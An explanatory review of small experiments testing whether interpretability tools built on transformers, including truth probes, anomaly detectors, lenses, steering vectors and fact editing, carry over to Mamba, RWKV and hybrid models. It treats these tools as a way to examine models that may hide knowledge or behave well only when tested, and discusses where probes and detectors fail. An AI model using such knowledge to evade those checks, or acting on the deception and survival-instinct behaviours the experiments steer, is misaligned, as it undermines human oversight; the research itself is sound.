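# What small-scale transfer experiments on non-transformer models show about interpretability durability

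## What do these experiments test, and on which kinds of model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Researchers read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction), change them, and try to work out which parts of the model produce which behaviour. Most of their tools were developed on one design, the transformer, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, researchers have tried the same tools in a small number of experiments on language models of other designs, mostly with between 130 million and 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They report that the tools work in many of these experiments. The significance of those results depends on how different the other designs are from the transformer, and on what "work" means.

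### Attention and recurrent state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, often a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Those layers have to move information between tokens. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model can predict "Paris" only if information about "Eiffel" reaches the last token.

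In a transformer, attention does this. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

y(t) = Σ a(t,i) · v(i), summed over i = 1 … t, with a(t,i) proportional to exp(q(t) · k(i))

A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The keys and values of all earlier tokens stay in memory, in the key-value cache. The cache grows with the text, so each new token takes a little more computation than the one before, and the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

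Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, frame the alternative as a matter of compression. Attention does not compress the context at all, whereas a recurrent model squeezes it into a state of fixed size and updates that state token by token. In the simplest case of their design the state is a single number h:

h(t) = (1 − g(t)) · h(t−1) + g(t) · x(t)

Here x(t) is the input at token t, and g(t) is a gate between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from x(t). Suppose the state starts at 0, the inputs are 10, 2 and 8, and the gates are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The state goes to 5, then to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, then to 0.1 × 4.7 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.67. The low gate on the second token left the state almost unchanged, and the high gate on the third nearly overwrote it. The first input accounts for 0.45 of the final 7.67, and nobody could recover the three inputs from that total, whereas a transformer's cache would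 still hold a separate entry for each token.

Mamba keeps many such numbers in every layer. Each update is linear in the old state, with coefficients that depend on the input, which makes Mamba a state-space model. The dependence on the input lets a layer ignore filler such as "um". A Mamba layer also contains a convolution, which mixes in earlier tokens, and a second path that scales the result up or down. It has no separate feed-forward network.

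RWKV, an open-source family of recurrent models, stays closer to the transformer's outline. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, describe its fifth and sixth versions, in which the state is a set of matrices, one for each of several parallel heads:

s(t) = diag(w) · s(t−1) + kᵀ · v

Each token adds the product of its key and value to the state, while the entries of w, which lie between 0 and 1, shrink what was already there. In RWKV version 5 (Eagle), w is fixed after training, but in version 6 (Finch) it varies with the input. This "time-mixing" step replaces a transformer's attention, and a "channel-mixing" step replaces its feed-forward network.

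These models are small. The Mamba models that Gu and Dao compare with other language models have 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the Eagle models of Peng and colleagues have 0.46 to 7.5 billion. Gu and Dao trained their models with the same dataset, tokenizer and amount of text (300 billion tokens) as Pythia, a family of transformers. If a tool behaves differently on a Mamba and a Pythia of similar size, architecture is therefore a more plausible cause than data.

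A hybrid combines attention layers with recurrent layers in one network, as the Jamba and Nemotron families do. Developers mix the two to keep some exact recall while using less memory. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) replaced half the attention layers of a 32-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones, which shrank the key-value cache by about half.

### What all these models share

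For all their differences, transformers, Mamba, RWKV and the usual hybrids pass information upward through their layers in the same way:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

This h is the vector for one token as it enters layer l, not the recurrent state above. F is what the layer computes from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. The layer adds its output, F(h(l)), to the token's vector, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In a transformer, F contains attention and a feed-forward network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) writes the same sum for Mamba, with a single Mamba block in place of both. After the last layer, the token's vector equals its initial vector plus the output of every layer.

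The recurrent state carries information from earlier tokens to later ones within a layer, while the residual stream carries it from layer to layer at a single token. All of these models have a residual stream, so a tool that needs only that can be applied to any of them. A tool that needs attention weights can't be applied to a purely recurrent layer, which never computes them, and transformers have no recurrent state for a state-reading tool to use.

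### The tools

Seven families of tools recur in the experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers them all.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations at one layer, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A *prediction lens* turns the activations of a middle layer into a guess at the next token. The logit lens applies the model's own final decoding matrix directly, while the tuned lens first applies a correction fitted to each layer, because middle layers may store information in a different format from the last one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that approximates an activation vector as a sum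 of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It is trained to balance accurate reconstruction against using few dictionary entries, and researchers then label each entry based on the texts that activate it most.

A *steering vector* changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers usually compute it by averaging a layer's activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't. They then add a multiple of this difference to the residual stream while the model writes.

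*Activation patching* measures whether a given activation matters. Sen Sharma and colleagues use the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", to which the model answers "basketball", and a corrupted copy with Pelé as the subject, to which it answers "soccer". They then rerun the corrupted prompt with one activation copied in from the clean run and measure how much of the original answer returns:

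indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". If it is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the patch, that one activation restored half of the lost answer.

*Circuit analysis* looks for the components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that completes repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, the circuit predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". *Weight editing* permanently changes the model's parameters. The best-known method, ROME, adds a simple matrix to one layer's weights so that the model names, for example, Emmanuel Macron as president of England, ideally without changing which country it associates with Joe Biden. In transformers, ROME edits a matrix in the feed-forward network. Mamba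 has no such network, so using ROME on it requires choosing a different matrix to edit.

### Four meanings of transfer

The claim that a tool "transfers" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies applying a claim about one model to another, and lists five ways two models might share a mechanism. The corresponding parts might do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to neighbouring parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space.

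Even near-identical models can develop the same component in different places. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia transformers of four sizes, with nine random starting points for each. These heads emerged at about the same point in training every time, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their location in the network varied much more. The models shared a basic architecture and training data, so a change of architecture should leave even more room for mismatch.

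A coarser scheme is more useful across architectures, because a method may transfer as well as a finding. Suppose a team has trained a probe to separate a transformer's lies from its honest answers. Its AUROC is 0.95, meaning that it has a 95% chance of scoring a random lie above a random honest answer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The team then turns to a Mamba model.

1. The method runs. The team can collect Mamba's activations, fit a new probe and obtain a score. For a probe this means very little, since a flexible enough classifier will fit something to almost any set of vectors. One standard check is to fit a second probe to random labels and see how much of the accuracy survives.

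2. The method works about as well. The new probe also reaches about 0.95, on questions that played no part in fitting it, and preferably on kinds of question it has never met.

3. The method yields the same finding. Suppose the work on the transformer had shown that honesty corresponds to a single direction, that this direction is clearest in the middle layers, and that a push along it changes whether the model lies. The third claim is that all of this holds in Mamba too. A probe could score 0.95 without any of it, for instance by picking up some other cue that happens to accompany lies.

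4. The artefact itself carries over. The original probe, with the weights fitted on the transformer, detects lies in Mamba. This is a very demanding claim. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a second model will generally place the same concept along a different direction, even if its vectors happen to have the same length. In practice someone would first have to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, and any success would then belong to the probe and the map together.

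Each step up the ladder is more useful in practice, although the order is not strict, since a finding can recur in a model on which the tool scores somewhat worse. If only the second claim holds, the team still needs labelled lies from the new model before it has a detector. If the fourth holds, it needs no such labels, which would matter a lot for a model whose lies people cannot reliably recognise.

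Barez and colleagues' survey distinguishes weak from strong universality, which gives some idea of how strong a claim these experiments are likely to support. Under weak universality, different models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, their internal representations converge as well. The third claim requires something like weak universality, and the fourth relies on strong universality. The survey finds support for weak universality in patterns that recur across models, but much less reliable support for strong universality, where results depend on fragile measures of similarity.

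### From existing models to unknown ones

Tools from transformer research have worked on Mamba, RWKV and a few hybrids. Most of the interest in these experiments comes from the inference that the tools will also work, perhaps after a little adaptation, on whatever architecture the leading developers adopt next. That inference goes well beyond the models tested. A tool is durable to the extent that it keeps working through such changes in architecture.

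Trott describes the general problem as one of sampling, in which researchers study a handful of models but want to draw conclusions about a population they have not defined. Durability is a harder case because the population includes models that nobody has built, so no sample of existing models can represent it in the ordinary statistical sense. Researchers therefore need a reason to expect the tools to keep working, such as a property that the tools depend on and that future models are likely to keep. The residual stream is an obvious candidate, though designers could drop it.

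Future models may use a different architecture because attention takes a lot of compute. Gu and Dao found that Mamba generates text with five times the throughput of similar-sized transformers, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues report up to 2.3 times faster generation from their 32-billion-parameter hybrid on long texts. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) also cited the prospect of completely new architectures as their motive for *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, an early test of steering, lenses and truth probes on recurrent models.

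A behavioural test needs only a model's outputs, so it can run on any architecture. Interpretability tools are most valuable when behaviour reveals little, as with a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. If those tools fail when the architecture changes, developers could have a more capable model and no working way to examine its internals until someone rebuilds the tools. Sen Sharma and colleagues ask whether methods built for one architecture apply to another, and answer with a "qualified 'yes'" for a single existing model with 2.8 billion parameters.

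Such results are not enough to establish durability. The experiments use a few small models, rarely test hybrids, and mostly try the methods most likely to succeed. The models being compared were also often trained on the same data.

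## What did the first test of steering, lenses and truth probes find?

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran the first broad test of these tools on Mamba and RWKV. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, the conference version of their 2024 preprint, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tried steering vectors, prediction lenses and truth probes, and concluded that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box". This is accurate in the narrow sense that all three ran on the residual stream of a recurrent model without any change to the method, but they did not work equally well. Truth probes did at least as well on Mamba as on a comparable transformer, and lenses behaved much as they do in transformers. Steering usually had smaller effects, and almost none for some behaviours.

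The study used different models for different tools:

| Tool | Recurrent models | Transformers | Same pretraining text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, about 3B parameters | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B | Yes (SlimPajama) |
| Steering, about 7B parameters | RWKV-v5 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | No |
| Lenses | Mamba 790M to 2.8B, RWKV-v4 1.5B and 3B | Pythia, including 1.4B | Yes (the Pile) |
| Truth probes | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B | Yes (SlimPajama) |

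SlimPajama and the Pile are large public text collections. For the steering tests, the team also fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV and BTLM on the same chat examples, OpenHermes 2.5. Llama 2 Chat came with its developer's own chat and safety training. The 7B pair therefore differs in architecture, pretraining text and chat training, so only the 3B pair gives much evidence about the effect of architecture. The study includes no hybrid models, and the team left out StripedHyena 7B because it contains attention.

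### Steering the residual stream

The steering method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed on transformers. Their data consists of two-way multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. Each question appears twice, once with each answer letter at the end. For layer l, the steering vector uses the activations at that letter:

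v(l) = mean of h(l) over answers that show the behaviour − mean of h(l) over answers that don't

The edit adds m · v(l) to the residual stream, with the multiplier m mostly between −3 and 3. Paulo and colleagues tested the same seven behaviours as the original work: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward sooner), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

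Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 on BTLM, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many behaviours, and sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2, but more predictably, since stronger steering sometimes had a smaller effect in Llama 2.

These effect sizes are hard to compare exactly, because the same multiplier does not mean the same steering strength in two models. Panickssery and colleagues normalised their vectors. Paulo and colleagues did not, arguing that typical activations differ greatly in size between models, so vectors of equal length would not have equal effects either. That is a fair reason, but it leaves open whether Mamba is harder to steer or the steering applied to it was weaker. A better comparison would increase the steering strength in each model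 until its text began to degrade, then compare the largest effects before that point.

The choice of layer causes another problem. For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues report the result from whichever layer gave the largest effect. Some flexibility in the layer is necessary, because the best layer differs between models and steering at a nearby one can be much weaker. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) includes a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small transformer, where steering three layers away from the best layer gave only 8% of its effect. Comparing models at one fixed depth could therefore make either architecture look bad by accident.

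But choosing the layer with the best score and then reporting that score inflates the result. Suppose steering did nothing, and each layer's measured change were random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest change among 32 independent layers would still average about 0.06, and among 64 about 0.07. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The changes would also go in the expected directions, because the rule takes the highest probability for positive multipliers and the lowest for negative ones. Noise alone could therefore make steering appear to have a modest effect in both directions.

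I̶t is unlikely that noise explains everything here.

The middle layers had the strongest effects in every model, a pattern that pure noise would be unlikely to produce. Taking the maximum effect across layers also can't explain why Mamba responded less than BTLM. Mamba 2.8B has 64 layers, while a transformer such as Pythia 2.8B has 32, so this rule should, if anything, inflate Mamba's result. The effect sizes are less certain. A more reliable estimate would require choosing the layer on half of the questions, measuring the effect on the other half, and repeating the test with random vectors of the same length.

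The near-zero results for sycophancy and refusal are weak evidence that the two architectures behave alike, because a test that shows so little effect in any model can't reveal a difference between two of them. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.63 for sycophantic answers without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added. The vector barely worked on these questions even in the kind of model they designed the method for, although it did change sycophancy in open-ended answers.

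For refusal, however, the same three figures in Llama 2 13B Chat were 0.78, 0.56 and 0.86, so the method can change refusal in a model with safety training. Mamba and BTLM were fine-tuned only on the OpenHermes chat examples, and may have had little refusal behaviour for a steering vector to amplify. The gap between RWKV and Llama 2 on refusal could likewise come from Llama 2's safety training. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out another weakness of the method, that it ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Researchers tested refusal at this scale more directly in 2026.

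### Steering the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers, because of their compressed state. The residual-stream results did not bear this out. The state does, however, offer a second place to intervene, and the team built a vector for it in the same way:

u(l) = mean of s(l) over answers that show the behaviour − mean of s(l) over answers that don't

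In Mamba, s(l) consists of two stored arrays per layer, one for the convolution and one for the state-space update. In RWKV, it is the matrices in the time-mixing step. Adding u(l) changed both models' answers, and using both vectors changed them slightly more. The joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and the second vector slightly reduced Mamba's response for survival instinct.

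The team's tentative explanation is that steering the residual stream already changes the state. The one-number state from the previous section shows how this could happen. If steering adds d to every input and the gate stays at 0.1, the state shifts by 0.1d after one token, 0.65d after ten and 0.88d after twenty. Editing the state directly would then largely repeat a change already under way.

The best-layer rule could also produce the shortfall by itself, if that rule applied here too. Suppose residual steering has an effect of 0.10 at layer 30 and 0.04 at layer 40, while state steering has an effect of 0.02 at layer 30 and 0.08 at layer 40. The separate maxima add up to 0.18, but they occur at different layers. The joint effect is only 0.12 at either layer, even though the two effects add perfectly at both.

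A practical advantage of state steering is that a single edit persists. The team asked RWKV for a story about dogs and changed its state once, at the last token before the reply. A vector made from "Use French" minus "Write in English" produced a story in French. A vector for text-message style produced a chatty message at a multiplier of 1 and just "U ok?" at 2. These are selected examples without scores, so they show that the technique can work but not how often it does.

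Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested three generations of Mamba, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, using directions for individual words instead of averaged behaviours. In one task, the model names a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit is meant to change its answer, for example from Canada to Brazil. An edit succeeds if the new word enters the model's five most likely next tokens. On Mamba-2, editing the residual stream succeeded in 87% of trials, editing the state in 77% and editing both in 99%. Random state edits of the same size never succeeded. On Mamba-3, editing both succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 98% for editing the residual stream alone.

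The interference was starker when the model had to use the new concept in a further step of reasoning. On Mamba-3, editing the state gave the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both places gave it in none. The results also depend heavily on the formula for the edit. With an alternative that exchanges the two concepts' coordinates, state edits on Mamba-2 succeeded in only 1 of the 335 category trials. Editing the state can therefore control the model's answers, but one good or bad result is weak evidence about state steering in general.

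Other follow-ups from 2026 pursue different goals. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) includes a small code-generation experiment that scales what chosen tokens write into RWKV-6's state. The effects ran in the same direction as those of scaling attention in transformers. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5 and report an average improvement of 8.27% on six benchmarks across seven models. They aimed to improve performance rather than steer behaviours such as sycophancy. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidate activations, so the edit amplifies most of a layer. None of these follow-ups repeats the original comparison on the seven behaviours.

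### Prediction lenses

The lens experiments test whether a recurrent model builds up its prediction gradually, as transformers seem to. Let U be the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for every token. The model's output can then be written from the viewpoint of any layer l:

output = Norm[h(l) + all updates from layer l onwards] · U

The logit lens drops the remaining updates, and the tuned lens adds its correction, A(l) and b(l):

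LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm[h(l)] · U

TunedLens(h(l)) = Norm[A(l) · h(l) + b(l)] · U

Paulo and colleagues fitted A(l) and b(l) on held-out text from the Pile to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They scored the layers' predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens left to choose between. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

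The first of these findings is almost guaranteed, because the logit lens is the special case in which A(l) changes nothing and b(l) is zero, so fitting them should rarely make the score worse. The correction can also improve the score by learning which tokens are common. In transformers, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers, but not the logit lens's. The steady fall with depth is more informative, since the fitting procedure doesn't force later layers to do better than earlier ones.

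The logit lens had much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in those of the other models, probably because of a design choice unrelated to recurrence. These Mamba models use tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. Decoding a token's vector before the layers have changed it much therefore tends to return the same token, such as "like" after "like". Pythia and RWKV-v4 use two separate matrices and don't have this problem, although the logit lens is also unreliable in the early layers of transformers.

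The appendices show that Mamba's tuned lens also had higher perplexity than Pythia's and RWKV-v4's at the same relative depth, at every size Paulo and colleagues tried. They again suggest tied embeddings as the cause, but that explanation is less obvious here because the tuned lens can learn to move a vector away from its own token. Comparing two Mambas that differ only in whether they tie their embeddings would test it.

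Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a lens reveals the concepts a model is using. Wang and Reid tested Mamba-2 2.7B on prompts that involve an unstated concept, such as Seattle in a question about the state where the Space Needle stands. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 on how highly it ranked that concept. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on three of six kinds of task and lost on the other three. A lens they built for the recurrent state beat both on all six. It scored 0.80 on arithmetic, against 0.67 for the tuned lens, and 0.71 on typing errors, against 0.28. The logit and tuned lenses, which read the residual stream, run on Mamba but miss information held in the recurrent state.

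### Truth probes and the "Alice" and "Bob" models

The last experiment is the closest to a safety application. People may one day need to check a model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one, on questions too hard for them to verify. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned transformers to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

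They then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that learned to predict the model's answers should fail on Bob's questions, while one that learned to track the truth should still work. Across eight transformers with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

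Paulo and colleagues repeated this on Mamba and BTLM with eleven tasks, fine-tuning a separate copy of each model for each task. They followed the original study in choosing the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well as the best on the kind of question used for training. This choice doesn't depend on Bob's questions, so these scores avoid the selection problem in the steering results.

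They also built an anomaly detector. It combines the probe scores from all layers, learns what they normally look like on Alice's easy questions, and flags prompts whose scores lie far from that pattern. The test is to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The average AUROC scores were:

| Probe | Truth, Mamba | Truth, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
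| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

A contrast pair is one question with each of its two possible answers attached. The last two methods look for a direction that separates such pairs without using truth labels. The figures here for BTLM on contrast pairs (0.71) and Mamba's discriminant-analysis detector (0.79) are averages of the task-by-task scores in the appendices. The published summary gives 0.52 and 0.82 instead. The 0.52 is probably a copying error, because it matches BTLM's score on the squaring task alone.

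With logistic regression, Mamba's truth probes averaged 0.76 and BTLM's 0.69, but nearly half of that gap comes from multiplication, where Mamba scored 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. Without that task, the averages are 0.75 and 0.71. BTLM's activations did contain the information, since the difference-in-means probe scored 0.85 on multiplication for BTLM and 0.87 for Mamba. On modular addition and squaring, both models were near chance with every method.

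The averages also mix tasks on which the model gave wrong answers under Bob with tasks on which it mostly didn't. On capital cities, Mamba's own answers to Bob's hard questions had an AUROC of 0.91 against the truth, higher than any probe's. The task about authors is a better test, because Mamba's answers there scored 0.21, well below chance, while the logistic-regression probe scored 0.79. We can roughly correct for this difference between tasks by measuring how much of the gap between the model's answers under Bob and under Alice a probe recovers. For difference in means, the appendix figures give about 76% on Mamba and 70% on BTLM, close to the 69% that Mallen and colleagues found for the same probe on transformers.

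This is the study's best evidence that a tool works about as well on a recurrent model. Contrast-consistent search also fell to 0.54 in both models when it was trained on all the examples, including Bob's. Unlike the sycophancy result, this shared failure is informative, because the same method scored about 0.7 in both models under other conditions. However, the tables have no baseline of random probes, and Mallen and colleagues had found that some random directions separate true from false reasonably well.

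Anomaly detection was weaker on Mamba than on BTLM with all six methods, but one task again accounts for much of the gap. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the logistic-regression detector scored 0.60 on Mamba and 1.00 on BTLM. Excluding that task raises the average on Mamba from 0.79 to 0.81 and lowers the average on BTLM from 0.84 to 0.83.

The detector could also succeed by picking up on a name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 of each type and tested the detectors on names not used in training. Detection on Mistral 7B, a transformer, got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition, and no detector worked across all the models and tasks tested. The anomaly scores for Mamba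 and BTLM may therefore partly measure how clearly each model represents the name. This objection applies less to the truth probes, because all their training prompts contained "Alice", so the name could not help separate true answers from false ones.

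## Do methods that trace or edit mechanisms carry over too?

Steering vectors, lenses and probes can work on the residual stream, which both Mamba and transformers have. Methods that trace or edit a mechanism have to work inside the layers, where the two designs differ most. Researchers have still adapted most of these methods to Mamba, usually with modest changes. The mechanisms they found broadly resemble those in transformers, but often involve a different component or a different token.

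### Locating and editing facts

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same experiments on Mamba 2.8B and Pythia 2.8B, starting with activation patching. They took 400 facts from six relations, such as which sport an athlete plays or which city a company is headquartered in. For each fact, they swapped the subject, as in the Jordan and Pelé example, and patched one residual-stream vector at a time.

In Mamba, the answer depended mainly on the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") and the late layers at the last token of the prompt ("played"). The switch between these two sites was abrupt. Up to layer 46 of 64, only the subject's last token had a strong effect, and after that the prompt's last token restored almost the whole answer. GPT models have the same two sites, but the switch was less abrupt in Pythia.

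Part of this pattern follows from the method. The two prompts differ only in their subject, so at the bottom of the network only the subject tokens can carry the difference. At the top, only the last token feeds the prediction. The effect also concentrates at the subject's last token and stays there through many layers, which is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it.

Mamba and transformers match less closely inside the layers. In transformers, feed-forward outputs matter at the early site and attention outputs at the late one. A Mamba layer has three main matrices: W_a feeds the convolution and the recurrent state, W_g feeds the gate, and W_o turns their product into the layer's output. The recurrent path mattered only at the late site, much like attention. But no part of Mamba had strong effects at the early site alone, so no part corresponds exactly to the feed-forward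 network.

This is awkward for ROME, which edits a feed-forward matrix. ROME treats a matrix W as a lookup table. The vector that reaches W at the subject's last token is the key, k\*. ROME searches for an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a rank-one matrix Δ (one column times one row) so that

(W + Δ) · k\* ≈ v\*

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of edit on all three Mamba matrices, layer by layer, with 2,000 invented facts. They scored whether the model ranked the new answer above the old one, whether it still did when the prompt was paraphrased, and whether its answers about similar subjects stayed the same. Editing W_o gave the best overall results. Edits to W_a generalised poorly to paraphrases in early layers, and edits to W_g failed suddenly at some middle layers. For both W_g and W_o, performance fell after about layer 43, close to where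 the subject's token stopped affecting the answer in the patching experiment.

Successful edits are weaker evidence about where Mamba stores facts. An edit to any of the three matrices could work across a range of early and middle layers, so success doesn't show that the edited matrix held the original fact. The test for success is also lenient, because the new answer only has to become more likely than the old one. An edit meant to change "France" to "England" would pass if the model gave "England" a probability of 3% and "France" 2%.

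The last comparison concerns how the models get from a subject to an answer. For one relation, such as a country's capital, let s be the subject's vector at a middle layer and F(s) the result of the rest of the computation. The team approximated F with a linear function:

F(s) ≈ β · J · s + b

J describes how the output responds to small changes in s, averaged over five examples, and β is a scaling factor. The approximation was right for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers. These shared failures make the result better evidence of similarity between the models than the two totals alone would be.

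### Why attention knock-out had to change

Attention knock-out was the only method that Sen Sharma and colleagues could not copy exactly. In a transformer, a researcher can cut the link from one token to a later one by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero and leaves the links between other tokens intact. If the model then stops giving the answer, that link was carrying important information.

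Mamba doesn't compute such a score, but its state update is linear, so we can calculate how much each input contributes to a later state, as with the 0.45 in the first section's one-number example. Subtracting that contribution should remove the input's influence.

The convolution prevents this plan from working. It runs before the state update and mixes each token with the three before it, so a token also enters the state at the next three positions. A nonlinear function then transforms the mixture, leaving no simple way to separate out one token's share. When the team subtracted only the direct contribution, Mamba could often still copy or recall information from the token they had tried to block.

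They settled for a cruder intervention, replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in about ten neighbouring layers at a time. This stops the token from passing its own information to any later token through those layers, whereas knock-out cuts only a single link.

On 700 facts, blocking information from the subject tokens hurt recall in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, where Mamba seems to pass on information about the subject. Blocking the other tokens, which specify the relation, reduced the probability of the right answer by up to half in the early and middle layers. Earlier knock-out experiments on GPT models had suggested a similar flow. The intervention on Mamba is cruder, though, and can't show whether information goes straight to the last token or passes through the tokens in between.

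Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) have since adapted knock-out to both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. If a version of knock-out cuts links only in the recurrent state, information can still leak through the convolution.

### A circuit for finding the missing name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tried to map the parts of Mamba 370M that solve one task. For example, the correct completion of "Anna, Ben and Carla went to the market. Carla and Anna gave a basket to" is "Ben", the only name that hasn't been repeated. Mamba 370M gets about 96% of such prompts right. Researchers first worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, a transformer.

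Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed one name in a prompt so that the answer changed too, then copied activations from the altered prompt into the original run. Of the 48 layers, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They also blocked all layers from moving prompt-specific information between tokens, then unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of unblocked layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to work mostly on each token separately.

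In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name one token forward, the recurrent state carries the names to the end of the prompt, and the layer's useful output goes into the last token. The team confirmed the shift by patching the convolution's connections one by one and finding that the effect came through the connection to the previous token.

They could also overwrite names by averaging the inputs to layer 39's state for each name, then subtracting the current name's average and adding another's. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well at the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time, so some earlier layer must already have compared the names.

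To look for the rest of the circuit, the team adapted an automatic tool called edge attribution patching. Testing every connection between layers separately is slow, so the tool estimates their importance from gradients:

score(i → j) ≈ (corrupted output of layer i − clean output of layer i) · gradient at layer j's input

The usual version adds these scores over all tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept a separate score for each token, which helps in a model that moves names from one position to the next. They also ran the usual version and pruned its result with a second tool, which left a circuit with 88% accuracy on new prompts.

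Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's map of the circuit still has large gaps. They don't know how the layers before 39 compare the names, or how the later layers decode the answer. They also didn't trace the circuit in a matched transformer. Their study is good evidence that circuit-finding tools can work on Mamba, but it provides little evidence about whether Mamba and transformers solve the task in the same way.

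### Induction with a one-token delay

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the architectures more directly. Besides matching features between models, they traced how Mamba 130M completes the pattern [A][B]…[A] with [B], as in completing "Harry Potter … Harry" with "Potter".

In a transformer's induction circuit, one attention head copies information about "Harry" into the vector at "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, a second head in a later layer attends to the token that followed "Harry" before, "Potter", and predicts it.

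To find Mamba's version, Wang and colleagues used random sequences with gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. They made a corrupted copy of each sequence by replacing B, then patched each layer's recurrent state just before the second A. Patching layer 17 lowered B's logit (the score the model converts into a probability) by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the gap. Patching layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0, and patching layer 12 lowered it by about 2 at the two longest gaps. Most other layers had little effect.

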